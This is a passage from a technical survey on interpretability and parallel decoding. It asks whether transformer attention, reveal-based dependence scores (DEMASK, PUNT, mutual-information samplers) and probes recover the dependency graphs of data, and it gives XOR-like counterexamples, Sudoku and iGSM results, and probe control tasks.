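and prove that it is above zero exactly when xⱼ is a direct cause of y. The proof assumes, among other things, that no hidden variable creates misleading links, that causes act only with a delay, and that the inputs vary continuously. In practice they use an approximation called layer-wise relevance propagation, which runs backwards through the network with modified gradient rules, and they average the absolute values.

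For XOR-like rules, the derivatives need to be squared or converted to absolute values before averaging. If we treat bits as ordinary numbers, XOR is a + b − 2ab, and its derivative with respect to a is 1 − 2b. That is +1 when b = 0 and −1 when b = 1, so the plain average is 0 and the average square is 1. The sensitivity therefore detects both inputs even though neither is related to the output on its own. This result follows from the formula; Wang and colleagues didn't test XOR. Text also consists of discrete tokens, so a small change in the input has no direct meaning.

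In their one-layer transformers, attention recovered the graph fairly well and agreed with the gradient-based scores. In four-layer transformers, attention revealed little about the graph, but on nonlinear data and data with long delays, gradient-based scores recovered it more accurately than they did in the shallow models. This matches the result for Potts sequences, where extra layers improved the predictions but made the attention map less clear.

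Wang and colleagues also shifted each input by one standard deviation and measured the effect on the prediction. The effects correlated strongly with the gradient-based scores, especially on linear data, which the models had learned best. The agreement shows that the scores describe the trained model correctly, but the model itself can have the wrong graph. The transformers learned false links when the data had hidden common causes.

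However, depth doesn't always spoil attention. Li, Al Jorf and colleagues (2026), in *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts*, examined TabPFN, a pretrained 12-layer transformer that predicts one column of a table from the others. They generated tables from random causal graphs with 5 to 12 variables, 300 graphs for each of two types of causal rule, and made the target a variable with no effects on the others. Then they tested whether the target's attention separates its direct causes from the remaining variables. The table shows the AUC for the linear graphs:

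| Layer | Predicting a category | Predicting a number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 11 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

Attention in the late layers reflects more than correlation. In layer 11, direct causes received an average weight of 0.276. Indirect causes also tend to correlate with the target, but they received only 0.076, the same as variables that aren't causes at all. The rise through the layers resembles the nine-token result, where the last layers also did best.

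Attention between the other variables was much less informative. The average head scored 0.51 to 0.52 on causal links among them, barely above guessing. When Li and colleagues trained a small classifier on the weights of all six heads together, it reached 0.60 to 0.68, so the heads together contain some information that no single head shows. Attention was probably more informative about the target because TabPFN has to predict only the target. That depends on which variables matter for the target, and less on how they affect one another.

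They also intervened on TabPFN's attention by adding a bias towards variables that a causal graph marks as relevant. When the test data differed systematically from the training data, this raised the AUC of the model's predictions by 0.011, while a random graph gave no improvement. The effect is small, but it shows that attention influences TabPFN's output in a way that depends on the graph.

Synthetic tests are evidence about trained models only if a trained model produced the attention. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) concludes that attention in models of gene activity mostly reflects which genes are active together, and adds little about which genes regulate others. But its synthetic validation simulates an attention map by adding noise and bias to a known network. This can check whether the scoring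 method works, but not whether training produces attention that contains the network.

### When to expect a match

Attention is most likely to match the graph when the model has to predict a token and can select the relevant tokens only through attention. A single attention layer based on position comes close to meeting both conditions, as does the first layer in the causal-tree task. Masked diffusion training makes the model predict every masked token, which is an advantage over TabPFN, where only the target's attention was a good guide. The second condition fails if later parts of the network can pick the relevant tokens out of an average, as in the bracket and parity models with equal attention.

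For attention to match the graph, there must also be only one set of inputs the model can use to make its prediction. Suppose every token in the nine-token dataset is visible except X2. The model can calculate X2 as Y1 − X1 or as Y2 − X3. If it always uses Y1 and X1, it can predict X2 perfectly while giving no attention to Y2 and X3, although both share a constraint with X2. Low attention to a token can therefore mean either that the token is irrelevant or that another one supplies the same information. Such redundancy may be common in ordinary text, where several words often support the same conclusion.

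If the dependency shows up in pairs of tokens, training has a direct signal for the right positions. XOR-like rules provide no such signal, so a researcher should first confirm that the model predicts the dependent token correctly. In a deep model, the researcher should also test the choice of layers separately on a known graph. The late layers worked in TabPFN and on the nine-token data, but the results on Potts sequences and time series give no reason to assume that they always will.

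Finally, the researcher has to examine attention in the context the conclusion is about. *Foundation Posteriors for Approximate Probabilistic Inference* (Wu and Goodman, 2022) gives some evidence that attention can follow a change of context. Wu and Goodman trained a transformer to fill in masked values in the text of short programs that generate random numbers. In the last layer, attention was mostly low between variables that were independent, or independent given a visible third variable. In a program where z is 1 if x or y is 1, the attention used to infer x changed depending on which other values were visible. But the paper shows only heatmaps, without a score. Each line of a program also names the variables it depends on, so the model could have found many of the links by matching names, which isn't possible in an ordinary sentence.

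## Measuring dependence by revealing a token

A more direct way to test whether two masked tokens depend on each other is to fill one in, run the model again and measure how its prediction for the other changes. Unlike an attention weight, this measure captures everything the model does with the new token, including indirect effects through other positions. But it requires many extra passes through the model, and if it reveals only one token at a time, it detects no dependence in a fully masked XOR-like triple.

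### Two ways to score the change

Ringel, Ali and Romano (2026), in *Dependency-Guided Parallel Decoding in Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, compare the predictions before and after the reveal by their total variation distance. For two distributions P and Q over the vocabulary, this is

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(v) − Q(v)|

with the sum over all tokens v. It is 0 if the predictions are the same and 1 if they have no token in common. The change at position i depends on which token fills position j, so they average over the tokens that the model predicts there:

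Dᵢⱼ = Σᵥ p(v at j) · TV( p(token at i), p(token at i | v at j) )

All the probabilities also depend on the text that is already visible.

Wang, Sharma and Li (2026), in *Neural Estimation of Pairwise Mutual Information in Masked Discrete Sequence Models*, use conditional mutual information instead. They calculate it as the average drop in entropy:

Iᵢⱼ = H(token at i) − Σᵥ p(v at j) · H(token at i | v at j)

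In the poker example, the second word has four equally likely values, and revealing the first word leaves only one possible. The expected total variation distance is 3/4 and the mutual information is 2 bits. For two tokens of a mod-3 triple whose third token is visible, the distance is 2/3 and the mutual information is 1.585 bits.

If all the model's predictions came from a single joint distribution, multiplying out the formula for Dᵢⱼ would give ½ Σ |p(u, v) − p(u) · p(v)|, which is the error from filling both positions at once. This is why the poker value of 3/4 equals the share of invalid hands. The expression is also symmetric in i and j, but Ringel and colleagues note that their scores generally aren't. With exact averages, this asymmetry can arise only because a model's predictions need not fit one joint distribution, as Asadov and colleagues showed with their two bits.

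An exact calculation has to try every token at every position. Wang and colleagues calculate that this takes 1 + N · |V| passes for a sequence of N tokens and a vocabulary of size |V|. The nine-token dataset needs 28 passes and a Sudoku grid needs 730, but 256 tokens with the vocabulary of iLLaDA would need about 40 million. Ringel and colleagues avoid most of these passes by drawing one random token for each masked position, which takes one pass per position plus one for the starting prediction. For 256 masked tokens that is still 257 passes, one more than it takes to generate them one at a time.

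### Predicting the scores from hidden states

Both groups therefore calculate the scores in advance for many examples and train a small predictor, a probe for dependence, to reproduce them from the hidden states of a frozen model. The probe then produces the scores for all pairs in the same pass as the model's ordinary predictions.

Ringel and colleagues' predictor is part of a sampler called DEMASK. It computes a query and a key from the last hidden state at each masked position, as an attention head does, and turns each dot product into a score between 0 and 1. Unlike attention weights, the scores from one position don't have to add up to 1, so a token can depend strongly on many others or on none. The predictor has about 26 million parameters, and Dream-7B, the model that supplies the hidden states, has 7 billion. They trained the predictor on about 500,000 masked texts. Each training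 score came from a single random token at position j, but a predictor that minimises squared error learns the average over such draws, which is Dᵢⱼ.

Wang and colleagues trained a predictor with about 100,000 parameters for a Sudoku model with 4.2 million, and a larger one for a protein model. They call it "far from perfect" but give no figure for how closely its output matches the exact scores.

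Both papers describe their training scores as "ground truth", but the scores come from the model's own predictions, not from the rules that generated the data. If the model hasn't learned a rule, a perfect predictor of the scores will predict no dependence between the tokens that rule connects. The scores are the right target for a sampler that only needs to match what the model would produce one token at a time. Anyone who wants the graph of the data would also need to check whether the model has learned it.

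Oved and Wolf (2026), in *Measured Coupling for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models*, avoid training a predictor by reducing the computation each reveal takes. They reveal only the most probable token at each of the 12 positions where the model is most confident. For each reveal, they recompute only the masked positions in the current block of 20 and reuse stored results for the rest of the text. On six test questions, the results correlated at 0.96 to 0.97 with those of full passes. A step of their sampler takes 1.2 to 1.5 times as long as a step of the method it builds on, which makes no reveals.

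Their score also has a sign. They take the log-probability of the leading token at position i minus that of its closest rival, and record how much this margin falls when they reveal the token at j. A positive score means the choices at i and j conflict, and a negative score means they support each other. Total variation distance can't distinguish these cases.

They also shuffled the measured scores among the pairs as a control. This lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76.3% to 40.1%. The sampler therefore relies on which pairs have which scores, not just on the overall distribution of scores. Kim and colleagues report no such control for attention.

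### Sudoku: known rules, but no score for recovering them

Sudoku looks like a good test of the mutual-information predictor because its rules are known. Two cells share a rule if they are in the same row, column or box. Each cell shares a rule with 20 others, so 810 of the 3,240 pairs of cells are edges.

Wang and colleagues used the predicted scores to decide which cells to fill together. Their sampler goes through the empty cells from the most to the least certain. Each cell it adds uses up part of a fixed budget, and the cost is higher if the cell is uncertain or shares information with cells already in the batch. They compared it on 1,000 unseen hard puzzles with filling a fixed number of cells per step, and with EB-Sampler, which limits the total uncertainty of a batch but ignores dependence between its cells:

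| Method | Average passes | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| One cell at a time | 53.9 | 61.6% |
| Four cells at a time | 14.9 | 52.4% |
| EB-Sampler, strict | 15.3 | 61.0% |
| Mutual information, strict | 15.2 | 63.6% |
| Seven cells at a time | 9.0 | 36.8% |
| EB-Sampler, loose | 9.9 | 51.2% |
| Mutual information, loose | 9.7 | 56.2% |

With 1,000 puzzles, the standard error of each percentage is about 1.6 points. The 2.6-point lead over the strict EB-Sampler could easily be chance, but the 5-point lead at the loose setting is less likely to be. So the scores probably help when the sampler fills many cells at once.

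These results don't show how well the scores recover the rules. Wang and colleagues write that the model learned the row, column and box rules, but their evidence is a picture of one partly filled grid. In it, the digit 1 can go in only two cells of the bottom row, and the mutual information between those two cells is high, at 0.44 nats (0.63 bits). They don't compare the scores of the 810 edges with those of the other pairs of cells.

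A score would have been easy to calculate, but a partly filled puzzle is unsuitable for this. As noted earlier, a puzzle with only one solution has no dependence left between its empty cells, so a positive value reflects the model's failure to fully solve it. A blank grid would be better. If all valid grids are equally likely, two cells that share a rule have log₂(9/8), or 0.17 bits, of mutual information, because knowing one eliminates one of nine digits for the other. Of the 60 cells that share no rule with a given cell, 24 have 0.02 bits each and 36 have none. An exact pairwise measure would therefore reach an AUC of 1. Sudoku is also an easy test for this reason, since its rules can be detected from pairs of cells.

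### Every score is zero in a blank XOR-like triple

In a mod-3 triple with all three tokens masked, revealing any one token leaves the predictions for the other two unchanged. Every pairwise score is therefore zero, whether we use total variation distance, mutual information or the margin of Oved and Wolf. Revealing a and b together determines y, and the prediction for y moves by a total variation distance of 2/3.

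This violates the assumption behind DEMASK's guarantee. Ringel and colleagues assume that dependence is sub-additive, meaning that revealing several tokens together changes another prediction, on average, by no more than the sum of the average changes from revealing each one alone. Here the joint change is 2/3, while the individual changes are both 0.

DEMASK builds a batch by repeatedly adding the token that depends least on those already chosen, and stops before the sum of the pairwise scores exceeds a limit, set to 0.04. The paper proves that if sub-additivity holds and the scores are exact, the total variation distance between the batch's distribution and that of one-at-a-time filling is at most this limit. In the proof, which adds the tokens one by one, each new token contributes an error equal to the average change in its prediction when all the earlier ones are revealed. By sub-additivity,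 this error is no larger than the sum of the token's pairwise scores.

In the blank triple the total is zero, so a sampler that relied only on these scores would fill all three tokens at once. It would satisfy the rule one time in three, and its distance from the true distribution would be 2/3 instead of at most 0.04. In the blank nine-token dataset of Kim and colleagues, all 36 pairs score zero, so the same sampler would fill all nine tokens at once and satisfy all four constraints one time in 81. Its distance would be 80/81, almost the maximum.

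The zeros are correct, since any two of the nine tokens are safe to fill together. But revealing a single token tests only pairs, so the zeros don't establish that a larger group is safe to fill together.

Measured against the triangles, an exact reveal-based score has an AUC of 0.5 on a blank sequence, as calculated earlier. The AUC rises to 0.63 once X2 is visible and to 0.97 once X4 is also visible, because these reveals turn three-way rules into pairwise ones. Attention has learned which positions share a rule, while the reveals measure which tokens are dependent given those already visible. A researcher who compared the two signals only on a blank sequence might therefore wrongly conclude that attention measures dependence better.

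### Confidence filters and evidence from real text

In practice DEMASK would avoid this failure, because it also has a confidence filter. Apart from the leftmost masked token, which it always fills, it considers only tokens whose leading value has a probability above 90%. In a blank triple no value exceeds 33%, so it fills one token and runs the model again. With exact scores, it would complete the nine-token dataset in six steps without error:

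| Step | Tokens filled |
|---|---|
| 1 | X1 |
| 2 | X2 |
| 3 | X3 and Y1 |
| 4 | X4 and Y2 |
| 5 | X5 and Y3 |
| 6 | Y4 |

As shown earlier, two steps would be enough.

Ringel and colleagues included the filter because tokens can be independent and still too uncertain to fill early. The proof doesn't use it, but the filter also limits the error from three-way dependence. Suppose three bits have pairwise scores of exactly zero. Filling them together can cause an error of up to 50% (in total variation distance) if each is a fair coin, but at most 3.6% if each has a value with a probability of at least 90%. Larger batches can accumulate more error. The filter doesn't help someone who reads the scores as a map of dependence, because the scores still miss XOR-like triples.

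Ringel and colleagues also tested the sub-additivity assumption on real text. They took 5,000 prompts with responses, masked each response in five random ways, and revealed up to six random tokens, first one at a time and then together. The joint change in another token's prediction exceeded the sum of the single changes in fewer than 6% of cases for every group size. The margin by which the assumption held grew with group size.

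This is good evidence that XOR-like dependence isn't the norm in text, but the groups were random, whereas DEMASK picks groups whose pairwise scores are close to zero. XOR-like groups meet that condition perfectly, so violations could be more common among the groups DEMASK selects, even if they are rare overall. A more relevant test would measure the violation rate in those groups.

Oved and Wolf ran such a test for their own sampler, which also adds up single-token effects. At each step they revealed the whole batch the sampler had chosen and checked whether the sum predicted the margins of the tokens still masked. On GSM8K, the sum put a token on the wrong side of the sampler's threshold in 3.7% of cases for batches of two or three tokens, and in 15.6% for batches of eight or more. When the revealed tokens mostly supported a prediction, the sum gave a margin of about 5.5, but the true margin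 was about 3.5. When they mostly conflicted with it, the two values were about −16 and −3.5. Several tokens therefore tend to carry overlapping information, which is the opposite of what happens in an XOR-like triple.

They also masked each token of a batch again and revealed all the others, to see whether the model would still predict the same value. The prediction changed for 0.8% of the tokens on GSM8K, compared with 2.9% for a sampler that used only a confidence threshold and took about as many steps. This check would catch an XOR-like triple, since it reveals the other two tokens together. Its low failure rate is therefore stronger evidence than the result from the random groups, although their sampler's confidence requirement had already excluded the most uncertain tokens.

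### Revealing half the candidates at once

Another solution is to reveal groups of tokens from the start. PUNT, a sampler by Azangulov and colleagues, draws a candidate value for every masked position and ranks the positions by confidence. It provisionally fills in the more confident half and runs the model. If a prediction in the other half changes by more than a set limit, PUNT drops that token from the batch. It then splits both halves in the same way and can run all the tests at one level in a single pass. For 1,024 masked tokens, this takes 10 test passes, while revealing each token separately would take 1,024.

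Revealing tokens in groups can detect an XOR-like triple. If a and b are in the upper half and y is in the lower half, y becomes certain and PUNT drops it. But the result depends on the split. Suppose the nine-token sequence is blank and the ranking is X1 to X5, followed by Y1 to Y4. The recursive version of PUNT halves the list and rounds down, so the first test reveals X1 to X4. This fixes Y1, Y2 and Y3, which drop out. X5 passes, and so does Y4, because it depends on X4 and X5 together. The next test reveals X5 without X4, so Y4 passes again. PUNT then fills the five X tokens and Y4 in one batch. This batch still isn't safe, because the fourth constraint holds only one time in three, though that is much better than one sequence in 81.

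The sampler's central assumption, independence stability, is that if a group of tokens leaves a prediction unchanged, so does every smaller group within it. Accepting Y4 requires an inference in the other direction, that because X1 to X4 leave the prediction unchanged and X5 does too, all five together must leave it unchanged. The assumption doesn't justify this inference, which fails for an XOR-like triple even though the triple satisfies the assumption. PUNT would wrongly accept four Y tokens when X1 and X5 are visible for the same reason.

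The assumption can also fail. Suppose two masked tokens each match a hidden coin flip 90% of the time. If one candidate value points to heads and the other to tails, revealing both leaves the probability of heads at 50%, but revealing either one alone would move it to 90% or 10%. Azangulov and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that a prediction is independent of a group exactly when it gives the group almost no attention. Attention weights can't be negative, so low attention to a group implies low attention to each of its members. But the first part of this argument infers independence from low attention, and that inference fails when information takes an indirect path.

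Azangulov and colleagues' measurements are more convincing. They generated 1,024-token responses with LLaDA and looked at the batches that PUNT had accepted. For each token, they revealed all the higher-ranked tokens in its batch and measured how much the prediction changed. The change stayed below their limit, no matter how many tokens they revealed. This measures the combined effect of the revealed tokens, which PUNT's own tests can miss, so such failures appear to be uncommon in ordinary text. They tested PUNT on text and proteins, but not on data with a known graph.

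### Changing one token while the others stay filled

The sampler in *Counterfactual Probing for Parallel Unmasking with Hidden Forest Structure* instead tests a pair of tokens by changing one of them while every other position stays filled, so it measures dependence in the sense of the pairwise Markov graph. This test works immediately in an isolated mod-3 triple because, with *b* filled in, changing *a* moves the prediction for *y* from one certain value to another, a total variation distance of 1.

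Testing every pair separately would take about N² · |V| passes, so the sampler combines tests. It assigns a random colour to each position, masks a group of positions of one colour, and changes all the tokens of another colour together. A single pass gives evidence about every pair between the two groups. The evidence for a pair is reliable if all the neighbours of the masked token are visible and only one of them has changed. For tokens with few neighbours, a random colouring meets this condition more than three quarters of the time, so a majority vote over many colourings finds the right neighbours. The sampler then fills the tokens identified as neighbours of many others, one at a time. Once the remaining graph is known, it fills a central token in each separate piece, splitting each piece in half, and repeats the process on the smaller pieces.

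The paper proves that the total number of passes, including tests, can grow more slowly than the sequence length N. Apart from logarithmic factors, it grows like N to the power 2/3 + 1/(9s), where s > 1 describes how quickly token frequencies fall from common to rare tokens. For s = 2, the exponent is about 0.72. The paper also proves that, for any sampler of this kind, either the number of tests must grow at least like N to the power 1/(3s) or the number of filling steps must grow at least like the cube root of N.

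These guarantees need strong assumptions. The true graph must be a forest (a graph without loops), which excludes XOR-like triples, whose graph is a triangle. Changing a token must also have a noticeable effect on each neighbour in every context, and rare tokens must be nearly interchangeable. Finally, the model's predictions must be accurate for every possible input, including the artificial sequences that the tests create. If the model was trained on real text, its training data may contain nothing like these sequences.

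The paper includes a synthetic experiment with known graphs: separate pairs, a path, a binary tree and a set of stars, each with 8,192 to 16,384 tokens. In all 120 final runs, the sampler never filled dependent tokens together, and its number of passes was consistent with the predicted slow growth. But the token predictions were calculated exactly from the known distribution, and the settings were tuned separately for each type of graph and length. The experiment shows that the search can find safe batches when every prediction is correct, but it doesn't test whether a trained model's predictions are good enough for the search to work.

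## Testing probes against a known graph

Probes can recover dependency graphs from hidden states with about 99% accuracy, even when the graphs are new to both the probe and the model. The model may have computed the graph, or the probe may have computed it from hidden states that contain only the information needed to do so. Even if the hidden states encode the graph, the model may not use it.

### How to ask a probe about an edge

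A probe can be trained to predict a property of one token, such as whether a quantity is needed for the answer, from one hidden state. To predict an edge between two tokens, it needs both of their hidden states, hᵢ and hⱼ. The training label is 1 if the graph joins the tokens and 0 if it doesn't. A probe can also predict a token's parent by scoring every other position and picking the highest. The labels come from the rules that generated the data, unlike those of the DEMASK predictor, which come from the model's own predictions.

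A linear probe can't detect edges in general, because its score for tokens i and j is a sum of one term for each token, f(i) + g(j). Suppose 1–2 and 3–4 are edges, but 1–4 and 3–2 aren't. The scores of the two edges add up to f(1) + g(2) + f(3) + g(4), and so do the scores of the two non-edges, so no threshold separates them. A linear classifier can't compute XOR for the same reason. Edge probes therefore combine the two hidden states in a way that isn't additive. A bilinear probe, for example, computes hᵢᵀAhⱼ, which multiplies every entry of hᵢ by every entry of hⱼ and adds up the products with learned weights A.

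If the graph is the same in every sequence, as in the nine-token dataset of Kim and colleagues, such a probe can memorise it. If each hidden state encodes its token's position as a list of eight zeros and a single 1, A can equal the graph's adjacency matrix. The probe would then reach an AUC of 1 even on new sequences, whether or not the model had learned any of the rules.

In a blank nine-token sequence, all nine hidden states may be identical. A probe that reads only hidden states must then give every pair the same score, so its AUC is 0.5, even though attention separates the edges from the other pairs.

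As in the stricter version of the shuffled-positions control, each sequence therefore needs its own graph, and the visible text must specify it. The probe's training data must also not include the test graphs.

### Grade-school mathematics with a new graph in every problem

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) built a dataset of this kind, iGSM, in *Physics of Language Models*. Each problem describes quantities such as the number of backpacks in a film studio. A program first draws a random graph in which a quantity can depend on up to four others. It then writes one sentence for each quantity that is defined directly and shuffles the sentences so their order doesn't reveal the graph. Other quantities, such as the total number of backpacks in a school, have no sentence and must be inferred from the rest. All arithmetic is mod 23 to keep the numbers small.

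The training solutions contain only the steps needed for the answer. Suppose X is 3 + 2, E is 3 + X, Y is X + 2, and the problem is to find Y. The solution computes X and then Y, but not E.

Ye and colleagues trained a 12-layer version of GPT-2 from scratch on problems that take up to 21 operations. It solved more than 99% of new problems with 21 operations and about 84% of those with 32. A solution counted only if every step was correct. To keep the test problems new, they reduced each solution to a template without names or numbers and used no template in both training and testing. The harder version of the dataset has at least 90 trillion templates, far too many to memorise.

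They then trained six probes. Two ask whether a quantity has been computed yet and what its value is. The other four concern the graph:

- **Dependence:** does A depend on B, directly or through other quantities?
- **Necessity:** is A needed for the answer?
- **Readiness:** could the next step compute A?
- **Next step:** is A both ready and needed?

The dependence probe's labels count both direct and indirect dependencies. If A depends on B and B depends on C, the correct label for A and C is "yes" even without an edge between them. A perfect score therefore wouldn't show that the hidden states distinguish direct from indirect dependencies.

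To test a pair, A and B, Ye and colleagues cut the text off after the problem, before the question, and append the two names between special markers. They then feed the last layer's hidden state at the final marker to a linear classifier. They keep the language model frozen except for a small trainable change to its token embeddings, the input vectors that represent tokens, because the markers did not appear in the model's training data.

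The table shows results for the harder dataset, with the question placed after the problem:

| Probe | 21 operations | 32 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence, pairs that depend | 99.3% | 99.2% |
| Dependence, pairs that don't | 98.8% | 98.7% |
| Necessity | 99.6% | 95.5% |
| Next step, quantities that qualify | 98.4% | 90.4% |
| Next step, quantities that don't | 99.3% | 98.9% |

The separate rows matter because most labels are negative. A probe that always predicted "no" would score 83% on dependence and 92% on the next step. Ye and colleagues ran the same procedure on an untrained transformer, and the trained model scored much higher.

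"Physics of Language Models: Part 2.1, Grade-School Math and the Hidden Reasoning ..." concludes that the model plans ahead, because the necessity probe succeeds before the first step of the solution. It also concludes that the model works out which quantities depend on which before it sees the question, even for quantities that the solution never uses. The paper calls this a skill beyond what the training data requires.

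The second conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The appended names pass through all 12 layers, and at each layer the model can attend to the whole problem, so it may not work out whether A depends on B until the names appear. The change to the embeddings also affects every token of the problem, so the hidden states aren't quite those of the original model. The result shows that an almost unchanged model can answer the question for any pair, but not that it had already answered it for all pairs. A better test would probe the original model's hidden states where the problem mentions A and B.

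The model's mistakes are better evidence that the necessity probe reads something relevant. Ye and colleagues replaced the question in some problems with a new one, which led the model to include unneeded quantities in some of its correct solutions. On problems generated with 21 operations, the probe had wrongly labelled about 80% of these quantities as necessary, although it was right for about 90% of all quantities. A probe that solved the task by itself would have no obvious reason to make the same mistakes as the model, although some quantities could be hard for both.

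### Later tests on pretrained models

Researchers still use the iGSM generator, for example in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), which studies the written reasoning of language models. Other work applies similar probes to models that weren't trained on the task.

In *LLMs Think with DAGs*, Zhong, He and colleagues (2026) probed a pretrained model, Qwen3-14B, on logic puzzles with known proofs. They gave the model the facts and rules of a puzzle followed by a single statement from the proof, and averaged the hidden states over that statement. Their edge probe takes the absolute difference between two statements' averages, entry by entry, and applies a linear score. This can't give the direction of an edge, so a second probe estimates how far along the proof each statement is. The probes did best around layer 25 and clearly beat versions given only the statement or only its words. Edges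 between distant steps of a proof became readable in later layers than edges between close ones. Ye and colleagues had similarly found that early layers identified necessary quantities close to the question and later layers identified those further away.

Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *H-Probes*, asked language models for the shortest path between two nodes of a small binary tree, and gave the nodes new random labels in each problem. They looked for a projection of the hidden states in which the distance between two nodes matches the number of steps between them in the tree. A probe trained on trees with up to 7 nodes also worked on trees one or two levels deeper, which suggests it hadn't memorised particular trees.

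But the probe may have learned something simpler than the tree. The hidden states come from the path the model writes down, and on a shortest path the distance between two nodes is the number of steps between them in the written answer. About half the problems ask for a single shortest path, and on those a probe could succeed by reading only the nodes' positions in the answer. This would also explain why the probe did worse when the model's path was partly wrong. Dawes and colleagues compared the probe with one scored on shuffled nodes, which doesn't rule this out. A baseline that uses only distance in the text would rule it out, as in the nine-token experiment.

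### The probe may do the computation itself

Even when the graphs are new and the probe can't use position as a shortcut, it may still work out the dependencies itself rather than read them from the hidden states. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the hidden states preserve all the information in the input, a powerful enough probe can learn any task from them.

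XOR is the simplest test case. Suppose a hidden state stores two bits, a and b, in separate entries, and the model has never combined them. A linear probe gets at most three of the four combinations right, for example by computing "a or b", so its accuracy is at most 75% if all four are equally common. A probe with one ReLU unit, which replaces negative numbers with zero, can compute

a + b − 2 · ReLU(a + b − 1)

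The probe's output is 0 when a and b are equal and 1 when they differ, so the probe is always right, although the model computed none of it. A linear probe can't compute the mod-3 rule either, because each of its scores is a sum of one term for a and one for b.

Linear probes can miss information that a model encodes. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a case in which researchers trained a model on moves from the board game Othello and tried to read the colour of each piece from its hidden states. Linear probes did badly, while probes with a hidden layer had error rates as low as 1.7%. Later, linear probes succeeded when researchers asked whether a piece belonged to the player about to move. The two descriptions differ by an XOR, because a piece is black if it belongs to the player to move and that player is Black, or if neither is true. The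 hidden states had contained the information in a form that the first linear probes couldn't read. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) therefore suggests that more complex probes may be justified if researchers use proper controls.

Linear probes can also succeed too easily. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a single layer of 1,000 ReLU units so that a linear readout could compute the AND of any two of 100 input bits. Each unit ended up with a weight of about 0.1 or −0.25 on each input, apparently at random. Newgas notes that other readouts can produce any other function of two bits. For XOR, three kinds of unit are enough. The table shows their outputs, with a constant of 0.05 added before the ReLU and the other inputs ignored:

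| a, b | P: weights 0.1 and −0.25 | Q: weights −0.25 and 0.1 | R: both weights −0.25 | (P + Q − 2R) / 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The layer was trained only for AND, but a linear probe can read XOR from it. The readout averages over many units of each kind, which reduces the noise from the other inputs. So when a linear probe detects an XOR-like property, we can't conclude that the model computed the property for a purpose.

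### XORs of arbitrary features in a language model

In the blog post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Marks (2024) found that a linear probe can read the XOR of two features from a large language model even when that XOR has no obvious use. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, had argued that a model that linearly represents two features may well represent their XOR too. Marks thought this was absurd and set out to disprove it. Marks took statements such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada", half of them negated with "not", put "Alice:" in front of half the statements and "Bob:" in front of the rest, and trained linear probes on layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B. A probe read the XOR of "starts with Alice" and "contains not" almost perfectly. When Marks shuffled the model's weights, the XOR probe did no better than the 75% that a linear probe can reach without any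 XOR information.

Marks worried that this should stop linear probes from working on new kinds of data. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for a on examples in which b is always 0. The labels for a and a XOR b are then the same, so the probe learns a mixture of the two features. When b is 1, the labels are opposites, and if the model represents both features equally strongly, the probe's accuracy falls to 50%. In practice, linear probes often transfer to new data. Marks suggested that the model may represent the XOR more weakly than the original features, and found some evidence of this in the hidden states.

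The replies offered several explanations:

- Shah expected XORs to be weaker because they are usually less useful. Some may still be useful, since combining a feature with "not" could help a model to process negation.
- One commenter proposed interference. If the vector for a changes slightly whenever b is present, the hidden state contains a small extra term proportional to ab. Since a XOR b equals a + b − 2ab, a linear probe can then read the XOR, although the model never set out to compute it.
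- Another passed vectors of random bits through ten random ReLU layers. A linear probe could read XORs if the input contained many copies of each bit, but not if it contained only one.
- A third tried to replicate the result with product reviews. Linear probes scored above 90% on the separate features but at most 75% on their XOR, which is no evidence of an XOR representation at all.

The interference explanation seems the most natural, since it doesn't assume the XOR has a purpose and still explains why shuffling the weights removed it. But the thread didn't settle the question, and the failed replication suggests the effect depends on the features or the model.

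### Control tasks and untrained models

Hewitt and Liang proposed measuring how much a probe can learn by itself. Their control task gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. Because the labels are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

They tested this on ELMo, an early language model. In the real task, the probe had to find the word on which each word depends grammatically. In the control task, each word had one of three random rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. With default settings, the results were:

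| Probe | Grammar | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 93.9% | 92.0% | 1.9 |

The probes with hidden layers find more grammatical links, but they learn arbitrary rules about as well. Their higher accuracy may therefore come more from the probes' own learning than from information in ELMo. The bilinear probe also has low selectivity, although one common way of restricting the probe during training raised its selectivity to 16.7.

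Barez and colleagues still describe selectivity as a way to check probes, but others have criticised it. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble real ones. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in a control task its label never changes, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that was only 19.8 points better at identifying parts of speech than at the control task. This made it look the least selective of the probes compared, but other tests in the paper suggested otherwise. The paper questions the assumption that hidden states can't contain information that helps with random labels.

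For XOR-like rules, control tasks have a more basic limitation, because they can rule out memorisation but not a simple computation inside the probe. A probe with a single ReLU unit can compute the XOR of two stored bits, but it is far too small to memorise random labels for thousands of words. It would therefore look highly selective even though the probe itself computes the XOR.

Shuffled labels, which Zhong and colleagues used, are a weaker control. No probe, however powerful, can predict labels on new examples if the labels follow no rule. Zhong and colleagues suggest that performance near chance shows a limit on what the probe can compute, but it shows only that the evaluation doesn't leak the answers. Any random control also needs many repetitions. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) compared random labels with random directions in the hidden states and found that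 the two controls differed more in the spread of their scores than in their averages.

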